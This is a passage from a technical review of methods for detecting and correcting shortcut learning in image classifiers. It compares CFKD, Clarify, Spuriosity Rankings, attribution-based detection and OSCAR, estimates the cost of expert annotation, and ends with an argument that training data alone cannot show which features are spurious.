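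The false counterfactuals help because they belong to the groups that have too few images. Suppose a classifier looks only at the watermark, and the software makes one counterfactual from each majority image in the symmetric training set. Every counterfactual then changes the watermark and leaves the mouth alone:

| Group | Before | Added | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not smiling, faint watermark | 392 | 0 | 392 |
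| Not smiling, bold watermark | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| Smiling, faint watermark | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| Smiling, bold watermark | 392 | 0 | 392 |

The watermark no longer predicts the label, so the classifier has to use another feature. The new images are also as varied as the majority images they came from. Giving extra weight to the eight original minority images would not add this variety.

True counterfactuals would help less. To change the answer of a classifier that relies mainly on the watermark, the software normally has to change the watermark. If it also changes the mouth, an unsmiling face with a faint watermark becomes a smiling face with a bold one, and the dataset already contains many such images.

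CFKD can also work when a minority group is empty, since it makes the missing images from majority images. Methods that reweight groups cannot do this, because the group has no images to reweight. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD remained effective on Squares and CelebA Smiling even when the shortcut matched the label in every training image. The generator still has to produce a combination absent from its training data, such as an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. That is probably easier for a watermark, which occupies its own corner, than for two features that are mixed throughout the image.

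### Results

Delzer and Bender ran one cycle of CFKD on each of their nine dataset versions. They generated four counterfactuals per image and retrained only the network's last layer. The table compares the results with those of the best rival method on each version, given the true group labels. WGA is worst-group accuracy, and all figures are percentages.

| Dataset version | AGA before | AGA with CFKD | AGA, best rival | WGA before | WGA with CFKD |
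|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 12.0 | 78.0 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 7.3 | 51.2 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 84.4 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 38.2 | 52.1 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 9.2 | 45.9 |
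| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 42.1 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 48.1 | 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest AGA on six of the nine versions. CelebA Blond is perhaps its most impressive result, because gender is a complicated shortcut and the other methods barely improved the classifier. But a classifier with a high AGA can still do poorly on one group. On the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, the corrected classifier was right only about half the time on its worst group.

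The lead on Follicles is too small to mean much. The test set had only about 150 images, and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on groups of equal size, came within 1.2 points on AGA and had a higher WGA, at 70.8%. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the 2025 paper gives the same AGA after correction (83.9%) but a lower starting value (65.9%).

CFKD failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where AGA did not improve and WGA fell by about six points. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactuals and found nothing obviously wrong. Some changed the cell structure and others mainly the colour, and the changes did not look like random noise. But they could not tell whether the altered tissue was realistic or whether it should count as cancerous. They tried several settings without success, and a full search would have required too many resources.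 In practice, an engineer would need a pathologist's help to begin diagnosing this failure.

### Who played the teacher

Almost all of these results come from the oracle teacher, which learned from unbiased data that a user would not have. The 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues compared it with three other teachers on Squares:

- A human teacher looked at pairs of images in a simple interface and chose whether to add or discard each counterfactual.
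- A mask teacher used a map of where the task feature lies in each image. It accepted a counterfactual as true if more of the change fell inside the marked area than outside.
- A random teacher added or discarded counterfactuals by chance.

The oracle, human and mask teachers all improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. The random teacher, which labeled the generated images unreliably, reduced it to guessing. The benefit therefore came from the teachers' verdicts rather than from the extra images.

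This test was easy for a person, who only had to say whether a small square had changed from dark to bright. The spurious correlation was also weaker than in the main experiments, with a correlation parameter of 0.6 instead of 0.96. If this is the ordinary correlation coefficient, the background matched the class in about 80% of images instead of 98%.

Bender and colleagues (2023) tested human teaching on two more realistic kinds of image. In the first trial, a classifier had to recognise blond hair in portraits whose brightness matched the hair label perfectly. A human teacher improved it about as much as the oracle did. However, most people can judge hair colour, so this is weak evidence about how well human teaching would work on tasks that require an expert.

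The second trial used the follicles, and the researchers acted as the teacher for three rounds of 100 counterfactuals. Before the trial, the software had only changed the size of a growing follicle to turn it into a primordial one. Afterwards, it also tried to remove granulosa cells, which suggests the classifier had begun to use the task feature. The researchers had no unbiased test set, so they could not measure how much its accuracy improved.

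The human trials thus did not measure correction with a medical expert as the teacher, which is the case that matters most for medicine. Delzer and Bender assume that an expert could classify even minority images with high accuracy. That seems reasonable for real images, but an expert may find counterfactuals harder to judge because they are artificial and some of the changes in the tissue images were almost invisible.

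### How much the oracle adds

The oracle may teach the classifier more than to ignore a watermark. In the 2025 paper, CFKD improved classifiers even when the designated shortcut had no correlation with the label. Bender and colleagues infer that CFKD must also have removed other, unknown shortcuts. But the oracle had learned from a larger dataset, so it could instead have taught the classifier more about the task.

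The same question arises in Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*. They applied CFKD to datasets in which one class is much rarer than the other, and did not designate a shortcut in advance. A rare class can create shortcuts by accident. If an irrelevant feature is present in half of all images, the chance that it is present in all $n$ examples of the rare class, or absent from all of them, is

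$$2 \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}.$$

With five examples, an irrelevant feature has a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly predicting the label, so if there are many such features, a few will probably do so. With many more examples, a perfect match is very unlikely, but weaker accidental correlations can remain.

Hackstein and Bender measured performance by the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most members of the rare class and raises few false alarms. With 100 smiling faces and ten times as many unsmiling ones, CFKD raised the score from 77.6% to 89.6%. Focal loss, a standard method that gives more weight to difficult examples, reached 83.3%. With 200 cancerous tissue images and thirty times as many healthy ones, CFKD made no difference. The oracles were trained on better-balanced data, so these gains too may partly reflect information missing from the original training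 set.

### How fair the comparison was

The evidence for CFKD comes largely from its developers. Bender led the work that introduced both CFKD and SCE, and wrote the 2026 comparison with Delzer, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper. CFKD's scores are identical on the five dataset versions that the two papers share. The 2026 results therefore do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

The comparison favoured the rival methods in one respect, though, because they received the true group labels. When Delzer and Bender gave them labels from SpRAy instead, the best rival's AGA fell from 82.7% to 78.3% on Follicles and from 68.7% to 64.6% on the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling. CFKD needs no group labels, so its scores stayed the same.

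But CFKD also had privileged information, because its oracle could correctly classify any number of new images, including ones from the minority groups, whereas group labels cover only existing images. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, most of which the network had already memorised, leaving few errors to learn from. DFR nearly matched CFKD on Follicles, the exception, where it had 93 images per group that the network had not fully memorised. An expert who can label a few hundred real images may therefore do about as well with DFR, which is much simpler.

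CFKD also seems to add less when the classifier starts from a better network. Bender and colleagues tested it on Camelyon17 with UNI, a large network already trained on many tissue images. CFKD raised AGA by 4.6 points (from 70.6% to 75.2%) when they trained only the last layer, and by 2.7 points (from 67.9% to 70.6%) when they trained the whole network. The gain for a small network trained from scratch was 23.4 points.

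### Judging many counterfactuals at once

Reviewing counterfactuals one by one takes a lot of an expert's time, so researchers have looked for ways to apply one verdict to many images. Bender and colleagues (2023) adapted SpRAy for this purpose. The software plots the difference between each image and its counterfactual, placing similar changes close together. The expert draws a box around a cluster of invalid changes, and the software treats every counterfactual in the box as false. In the portraits with altered brightness, this worked about as well as judging images separately. However, the method depends on the plot separating valid changes from invalid ones, and SpRAy's clusters have often been unreliable.

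A newer method avoids clustering by controlling what each counterfactual changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large general-purpose image network and a dictionary of directions in its internal activations. Each direction should represent one visual property. The software moves an image's activations along one direction, and a diffusion model turns the result back into an image. All the counterfactuals for that direction should change the same property, so the teacher can look at a few pairs and give one verdict for the whole set. The method needs no gradients and generates counterfactuals up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods.

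In one demonstration, a classifier had to distinguish freight from passenger railway cars. One direction had the automatic label "tracks", but the image pairs showed that it represented a central view down a receding track, which should not affect the classification. A single round of CFKD on this direction raised AGA from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the error.

The reduction in human supervision depends on directions that separate task features from shortcuts. If one direction both enlarged follicles and added cell layers, no single verdict would be right, and a wrong verdict would affect every image in the set.

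### Marking irrelevant regions

Before CFKD, researchers had people correct a classifier's explanations directly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked an expert to mark the parts of the input that should not matter. Training then penalised the classifier for responding to them. In simplified form, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\text{error on the labels} + \lambda \sum_i A_i\, g_i^2.$$

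Here $g_i$ measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in pixel $i$, $A_i$ is 1 if the expert marked that pixel and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For CelebA Smiling, an expert would mark the corner that contains the watermark. The classifier could still use the watermark, but doing so would increase the penalty, so training would favour using the mouth instead.

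Ross and colleagues also used their penalty without annotations to produce several classifiers with different decision boundaries. This avoids the annotation work, but someone still has to choose the classifier that uses the right features.

In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects a classifier through an exchange with it. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) cites a 2019 example by Teso and Kersting in which users correct explanations that the software generates. In a similar procedure described in *Talking Back* (2025), an annotator marks the parts that an explanation wrongly presents as relevant. The corrections can then produce new training examples. The 2023 paper by Bender and colleagues describes how the software copies the affected images, replaces the shortcut with noise or another pattern, and keeps the label. This resembles CFKD, except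 that the person has to find the shortcut and say where it is.

Both approaches suit a watermark better than a hospital's colour cast or the size of a follicle, which have no separate region to mark. Even for a watermark, an attribution map may be ambiguous, because it can highlight the same corner whether the classifier relies on the watermark's presence or its opacity. Bender and colleagues also cite user studies in which attribution maps were no more helpful than similar training images for judging a classifier's decisions.

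### Describing the error in a sentence

A person who notices a pattern in a classifier's mistakes can often describe it in a few words. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) turns such a description into a correction. It shows the user validation images from one class, with the correctly classified images on one side and the misclassified ones on the other. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." For waterbirds that the classifier mistakes for landbirds, the answer might be "forest".

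The system then uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to score how well each image fits the description. Images above a threshold count as having the feature. The user sees how this divides the images and receives an error score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{error score} = 2 \times (\text{balanced accuracy} - 0.5)$$

Balanced accuracy measures how well the division separates the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. If 80% of the mistakes fall above the threshold and 70% of the correct answers fall below it, balanced accuracy is 75% and the error score is 0.5. A user who gets a low score can try another description.

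Once the user has finished, the system divides the training images of that class in the same way and retrains the last layer of the classifier. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the larger of the losses on the two parts:

$$\max\left(\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{with feature}}),\ \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{without feature}})\right)$$

Suppose 95% of the waterbirds are on water, with a loss of 0.1, and the other 5% are in forests, with a loss of 0.9. The average loss is only 0.14, so ordinary training does little to improve the classifier on the forest images. The new objective is 0.9 and falls only if the classifier improves on those images. The short phrase has in effect given every image in the class an approximate group label.

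Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. All were native English speakers with some programming experience, but they did not need to know machine learning. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. The table compares the retrained classifiers with others built on the same CLIP network. All values are percentages.

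| Method | Waterbirds, WGA | Waterbirds, average accuracy | CelebA, WGA | CelebA, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Training with balanced classes | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Clarify, mean of participants | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Group DRO with true group labels | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

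On CelebA, a few minutes of work by a typical participant brought WGA within six points of a method that used every group label. The gain on Waterbirds was much smaller, and average accuracy fell by about 12 points. The best participants' results roughly matched those of Group DRO on both datasets.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. Lee and colleagues used each participant's best description, judged by the retrained classifier's worst-group accuracy. Without group labels, a user could not make that choice and would have to rely on the error score. Many descriptions were also poor. Some participants wrote "forest" or "men", which fit the known shortcuts, but others wrote "eyes" or "a bird with no head". Some only named the class or described the most conspicuous objects.

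Participants found problems that the researchers had not expected. In CelebA, they noticed that the classifier often failed on dirty-blond and bleach-blond hair. Lee and colleagues then used the system themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and identified 31 groups of images on which a classifier did badly. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

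Clarify requires less of the user than CFKD does. The user only has to see what the classifier's mistakes have in common, and doesn't have to decide whether the classifier should use that feature. But the validation set must contain enough mistakes to show a pattern. The Waterbirds validation set has many birds on unusual backgrounds, whereas one like Delzer and Bender's has only two images in each minority group, which is too few.

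The system is also harder to use on medical images. A layperson may not see what a set of misclassified tissue slides has in common, and a pathologist may see it but be unable to describe it in a short phrase. Even with a good phrase, the system depends on CLIP to find matching images, and Lee and colleagues warn that CLIP has limited coverage of medical imaging.

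## What expert work costs and how reliable it is

The amount of human work varies widely between methods with a person in the loop. Participants in the Clarify study spent only a few minutes on each dataset, whereas CFKD needs a teacher to judge every counterfactual image. Researchers often object that such methods do not scale, but supporting that objection requires measurements of the work each method requires.

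### A worked budget

Suppose a two-class dataset has 1,000 images and a person needs ten seconds to judge one image or one pair of images. If the software makes four counterfactuals from each image, the teacher has 4,000 pairs to judge, which takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours.

The table compares this with other designs. The time for viewing a few images per class is an estimate from *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), and the time for writing a sentence is the average from the Clarify study. The numbers of clusters and ranked images are assumptions.

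| What the person does | Amount of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Label every image for one known shortcut | 1,000 images | 2.8 hours |
| Inspect clusters of attribution maps | 20 clusters at one minute each | 20 minutes |
| Review the top of a ranked list | 100 images | 17 minutes |
| Judge counterfactual pairs | 4,000 pairs | 11 hours per round |
| View a few images per class for each internal feature | 2 classes at 30 to 40 seconds each | About 1 minute |
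| Describe the classifier's errors in a sentence | One sentence, perhaps after several attempts | 2.7 minutes |

The short tasks take little time because software has already sorted the images, and they are only useful if it sorted them well. For example, when SpRAy's clusters are unusable, an engineer who needs group labels may have to annotate the images manually, as in the first row. Delzer and Bender consider manual annotation often infeasible, but they know of no broadly suitable alternative besides SpRAy.

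Ten seconds is probably too short for a tissue image. Wang and colleagues' crowd workers seem to have taken about 45 seconds per task, judging by their pay. At that speed, 4,000 pairs would take 50 hours.

The total also grows with the number of classes and the number of rounds. If the software makes $c$ counterfactuals of each of $N$ images towards every other class, the teacher's time is

$$T = N \cdot c \cdot (K-1) \cdot R \cdot t,$$

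where $K$ is the number of classes, $R$ the number of rounds and $t$ the time per judgement. Three rounds with two classes take 33 hours, and a single round with ten classes takes 100. An engineer can reduce this by showing the teacher only a sample. The three rounds of 100 counterfactuals in CFKD's follicle trial would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each.

A CFKD teacher only decides whether the class has really changed, so the same judgement covers any shortcut. Group labels, however, require a separate mark for each shortcut, and every yes-or-no shortcut doubles the number of groups. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses a skin-lesion dataset with seven known artefacts, which can occur in 128 combinations. Marking all seven in 1,000 images would take 19 hours, and each combination would have fewer than eight images on average.

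Group labels remain valid after retraining because they describe the images. Counterfactuals and attribution maps are specific to one classifier, so someone has to judge new ones each time it is retrained.

These totals exclude the work of setting up the software. If an engineer using SpRAy tries three layers, two ways of plotting and four clustering algorithms on each of two classes, there are 48 results to inspect. At a minute each, that takes 48 minutes before the expert has judged anything. The engineer may also need the expert's help to recognise which result is meaningful.

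### Spuriosity Rankings

Wang and colleagues designed their method so that a person makes a few decisions per class and software applies them to every image. They demonstrated it on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which have about 1,300 training images each.

The method starts from a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. This training tends to make neurons easier to interpret. For each class, software selects the five neurons in the last layer before the output that contribute most to the class score. A neuron's contribution is its average activation multiplied by its weight in the score.

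For each neuron, a person sees the five images in the class that activate it most, each with a heatmap and an altered copy that exaggerates whatever the neuron responds to. The person decides whether the neuron responds to the object itself or to something else, such as the background. One neuron responded to flowers, which are the object itself for the class "daisy" but not for "monarch butterfly".

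Software then scores every image $x$ of class $c$ by how strongly it activates the neurons that the person marked as spurious:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|} \sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $S(c)$ is the set of marked neurons, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. Suppose the only marked neuron for otters responds to water, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. An otter in a river with activation 3 scores 2, and an otter on dry land with activation 1 scores −2. Sorting by this score groups the otters on land without anyone having to label them.

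People judged 5,000 class-neuron pairs across all 1,000 classes and marked 630 as spurious, in 357 classes. Wang and colleagues then tested 89 networks on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images of those classes. Every network did worse when the spurious features were absent, typically by 10% to 30%. Retraining only the last layer on the 100 lowest-ranked images per class reduced this gap to below 5% in the five networks they tried, but lowered overall accuracy by 1% to 3%.

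At 30 to 40 seconds per class, one person could review all of ImageNet in 8 to 11 hours. CFKD's teacher would need about the same time for one round on 1,000 images. But the ImageNet estimate assumes one reviewer and a good interface, and the actual study took much more labour. For the 768 classes that earlier work had not covered, 137 crowd workers completed an average of 140 tasks each, at $0.10 per task and about $8 an hour. That comes to 19,200 tasks, $1,920 and 240 hours, or 19 minutes per class. The task count works out to five verdicts per pair, and the majority verdict was used.

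The work still grows with the number of classes, because a judgment about a feature for one class may be wrong for another. In the study, 63.8% of the spurious features were also task features for a different class.

Wang and colleagues do not think a person is strictly necessary, but they value human involvement because it lets people see what the classifier may depend on and decide what it should ignore. To save costs, they suggest that software could outline the object and mark a neuron as spurious if most of its heatmap falls outside the outline. This should work for water around an otter, but it would fail for the size of a follicle, since the heatmap of a neuron that responds to size would probably lie on the follicle itself.

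The correction also needs enough images without the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets have only 8 minority images per class, so the lowest 100 places in even a perfect ranking would contain those 8 and 92 majority images.

### Detecting planted shortcuts

Cheap human judgements are only useful if they are right. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know what to look for. They compared three types of explanation:

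- Attribution maps, made with four methods. One of them, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image.
- Concept scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept direction (CAV). The user has to choose the concept and supply example images.
- Rankings of training images by their estimated influence on the classifier's error for a given test image.

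The classifiers estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a shortcut in one class of the training data. To check that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as relying on the shortcut if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the shortcut's class, and as normal if it reassigned fewer than 10%, whichever planted feature they added.

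They first compared the explanations by computer, scoring the attribution maps for similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. On hand X-rays with a tag, maps from the classifier that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. With a blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. TCAV also missed the blur, and it detected the tag and the stripes only when the user tested for them by name. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not show that anything was wrong.

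The maps also produced false positives. Even when the classifier ignored the tag, its maps for tagged images scored 0.46 to 0.61 when compared with the ideal map for the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

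| Explanation | Normal classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Shortcut classifier, not warned | Shortcut classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the shortcut classifier. Their median rating was 2, compared with 3, the middle of the scale, for people who had TCAV but no warning. The explanations were of some use to other unwarned participants, since those with SmoothGrad rated the shortcut classifier one point below the normal one. But a median rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop anyone from deploying the classifier.

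These are ratings rather than detection rates, so they do not measure how many people noticed the shortcut. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and a quarter had no familiarity with the field. A radiologist looking at X-rays might do better, but would still face the same false alarms and faint traces of blur.

### Explaining where a classifier fails

A person can also look for a pattern in the classifier's mistakes, as Clarify's users did. Slice discovery algorithms help by finding slices, which are groups of similar-looking images that the classifier often misclassifies. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slices.

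Johnson and colleagues recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each student saw 12 slices of everyday photographs in which a network had to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. Some slices came from one of two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the network's mistakes. For each slice, the student described a kind of image on which they thought the network did badly. The researchers then collected other images that matched the description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than usual.

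They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those were correct. The share correct was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for a random sample of mistakes. Only Domino was significantly better than the random sample.

The students could not have recognised a wrong description by how well it fitted the slice. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60% were correct, about the same as for all descriptions of the algorithms' slices (61%). Because the algorithms look for errors, a slice may include the few snowy photographs on which a network failed and leave out the many on which it succeeded. "Photographs with snow" would then fit the slice perfectly but wrongly suggest that the network tends to fail on snowy photographs.

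The students also often disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' slices. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions.

The students took between 30 and 55 minutes, or about 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per slice. To check their answers, Johnson and colleagues also labelled up to 40 matching images by hand for each description. The time spent writing descriptions may therefore be only part of the total work.

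### Judging whether a feature is relevant

Even when software names a feature clearly, people may disagree about whether the classifier should use it. Enouen and Galhotra studied this with concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a set of understandable concepts and then use those scores to classify it. Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious in classifiers that tell waterbirds from landbirds or cats from dogs.

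The two students who reviewed the same classifier agreed 97.9% of the time on birds and 82.4% on cats and dogs when the concepts were image patches, but only 51.4% and 44.8% when the concepts were words. Part of the difference may come from the number of concepts, since the patch-based classifiers had about 100 to 200. If the figures count concepts that both students left alone, some of the agreement on patches was easy to reach. The students disagreed even though the animals were familiar and the instructions had explained spurious correlations with the example of wolves in snow.

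A mistake that people share is harder to notice than a disagreement between them. Müller and Klausing (*When more precision is worse*, 2026) showed people a simulated system that classified images of trespassers on railway tracks as dangerous or not. To explain a decision, the system displayed other images it treated as similar. If it used the person's distance from the tracks, for example, that distance stayed the same across the images, while features it did not use varied. Participants rated the system higher when it kept relevant features constant. But they generally did not mind when it also kept the irrelevant background constant, and sometimes they preferred it. They may have assumed that greater similarity between the images meant the system was more precise.

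Better explanations help only to a degree. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a user study of charts that explain biased models, adding explicit values for the size and direction of each feature's effect improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations. Perception of bias rose by only 0.22, and trust fell by 0.26. Extra information can also win support for a model that does not deserve it, as the title of *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) indicates. In that study, 83 people received explanations with different amounts of additional material, such as accuracy statistics.

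### Shortcuts people cannot see

Some shortcuts are invisible even to an expert who knows about them. Neural networks can determine a patient's sex or race from medical scans in which clinicians cannot reliably recognise either. If a disease is more common among the men in a training set, a classifier can use signs of sex that no radiologist would notice to predict the disease. Even if an attribution map highlighted the right area, the radiologist would see nothing unusual there.

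Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced a method for this problem, called OSCAR. It compares three networks:

- the test model, which is the classifier under suspicion;
- the attribute model, which predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex;
- the baseline model, which performs the same task as the test model but learned from data in which the attribute and the label are roughly uncorrelated.

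Software divides every attribution map into regions and ranks them by importance. The median rank of each region across all images gives one profile per network. If the test model uses signs of sex, its profile should resemble that of the attribute model. But the two might also be similar because both networks look at the lungs, so OSCAR uses a partial correlation to remove what the baseline model can explain:

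$$\rho_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}}$$

$T$, $A$ and $B$ stand for the profiles of the test, attribute and baseline models. Suppose $T$ and $A$ each have a correlation of 0.5 with $B$. If the correlation between $T$ and $A$ is 0.25, their partial correlation is 0, and the baseline explains all of the similarity. If the correlation between $T$ and $A$ is 0.8, their partial correlation is 0.73, which suggests that the test and attribute models share something the baseline doesn't explain.

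Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on chest X-rays in which sex matched the diagnosis in 99.5% of the training images. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the regions, and fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. The partial correlation was 0.89 on brain scans in which sex correlated strongly with Alzheimer's disease.

They also showed that finding information about sex inside a network does not establish how much the network depends on it. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the internal activations of a biased X-ray network with an AUROC of 0.92, and from those of the balanced network with an AUROC of 0.91, although the balanced network depended on sex much less for its diagnosis.

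OSCAR can replace an expert's visual inspection, but someone must still choose which attribute to test. It needs a label for that attribute on every training image. Hospitals usually record a patient's sex, so this label may require no extra annotation, but OSCAR would miss an unrecorded property of the scanner. The images must also be aligned so that a region shows the same part of the body in each, and there must be enough balanced data to train the baseline. An engineer with attribute labels could detect the problem more simply by computing worst-group accuracy (WGA); OSCAR mainly adds a map of the regions involved.

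That map may not be enough to correct the classifier. Achara and colleagues used it to reduce the influence of suspicious regions at test time. On CelebA's hair-colour task, this raised one network's WGA from 20.8% to 74.8%. On chest X-rays, the same network improved only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and another got slightly worse. Signs of sex seemed to be spread across the whole X-ray, perhaps partly because of the shadow of breast tissue, so there was no small region to suppress.

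### Comparing automatic methods with people

These studies show that an automatic method does not have to be perfect to match a human expert, because experts make mistakes too. Experts' mistakes matter more when most suspected shortcuts are harmless.

Spuriosity Rankings reports 5,000 pairs, 630 of them marked as spurious. If those labels are all correct and one person judges each pair correctly 90% of the time, that person would find 567 of the spurious features but also wrongly mark 437 task features, so 44% of the marks would be wrong. A majority vote of five such people would take five times the work but, if their errors were independent, would be right 99% of the time and wrongly mark only about 37 task features. If people make the same mistakes, as Müller and Klausing's participants seemed to, more votes will not correct them.

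Enouen and Galhotra gave the students' word-concept task to GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, which marked more concepts as spurious than the students did. They then retrained the classifiers using each set of judgements. WGA on Waterbirds was 25.8% before correction, 51.9% with the students' judgements and 58.3% with the language model's. On cats and dogs, it was 84.5% before correction, 89.3% with the students' judgements and 87.5% with the language model's. The Waterbirds results varied too widely between runs to show that the language model was better, but it was at least competitive with people who were not bird experts.

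A comparison for medicine would give pathologists and software the same suspected shortcuts, including some harmless features, and count both the shortcuts they miss and the task features they wrongly reject. CFKD's oracle teacher is a stricter standard than a pathologist working through 4,000 pairs, so an automatic teacher could be much less accurate than the oracle and still be as reliable as the person it replaces.

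## Why training data alone cannot say which features are spurious

Software that replaces the expert needs information about the classifier's intended task. It cannot infer the task from the training data alone, because two different tasks can produce exactly the same data.

### Two tasks with the same labels

Suppose every waterbird in a collection of photographs is on water and every landbird is on land. One engineer wants a classifier that names the bird, so annotators write 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. Another wants a classifier that names the habitat, so annotators write 1 for water and 0 for land. Both engineers end up with the same photographs and the same labels. Any training procedure that sees only these data will fail one of them:

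1. The input is the same in both cases, so the procedure produces the same classifier.
2. For a new photograph of a waterbird on land, the right answer is 1 for the first engineer and 0 for the second.
3. The classifier gives a single answer, which is wrong for one of them.

Choosing at random does not help, because a procedure that answers 1 with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ for one engineer and $1-p$ for the other, which averages 50%. A larger network or more photographs of the same kind would not help either. The argument also applies to software that searches for spurious features. If it named the background, it would be right about the first task and wrong about the second.

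The formal definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes this dependence on the task explicit. It starts from the input features $F_{\text{input}}$ and a subset $F_{\text{relevant}}$ that is relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation $c(f_i, f_j)$ between an input feature $f_i$ and a target feature $f_j$ is spurious if

$$f_i \in F_{\text{input}} \quad\text{but}\quad f_i \notin F_{\text{relevant}}.$$

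Software can compute $c$ from the data, but somebody has to supply $F_{\text{relevant}}$, which depends on the task. If the task is to name the habitat, $F_{\text{relevant}}$ includes the background but not the shape of the bird.

Collecting a more representative sample would weaken sampling-induced correlations, which come from how people gathered the data. But a world-induced correlation, such as the one between follicle size and stage, would remain even in a perfectly representative sample.

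The strength of a feature's correlation with the label does not show whether the feature is relevant to the task either. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranked groups of features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. In a dataset of films labelled by genre, some features of appearance and surroundings ranked above several features that were mostly relevant to the task.

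### When the correlation has exceptions

Most real datasets contain a few exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. If their labels follow the bird, this suggests that the task is to name the bird. But the labels could also be mistakes. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example in which the exceptions leave the question completely open. Images of handwritten digits have one of two shapes and one of two colours, and neither always matches the label:

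| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Half of the images come from each of two sources, but nobody recorded which. Two different histories produce exactly this table:

- Shape determines the label, apart from 25% random errors. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images from one source and 90% from the other.
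- Colour determines the label, apart from 15% random errors. Shape matches the label in 80% of the images from one source and 70% from the other.

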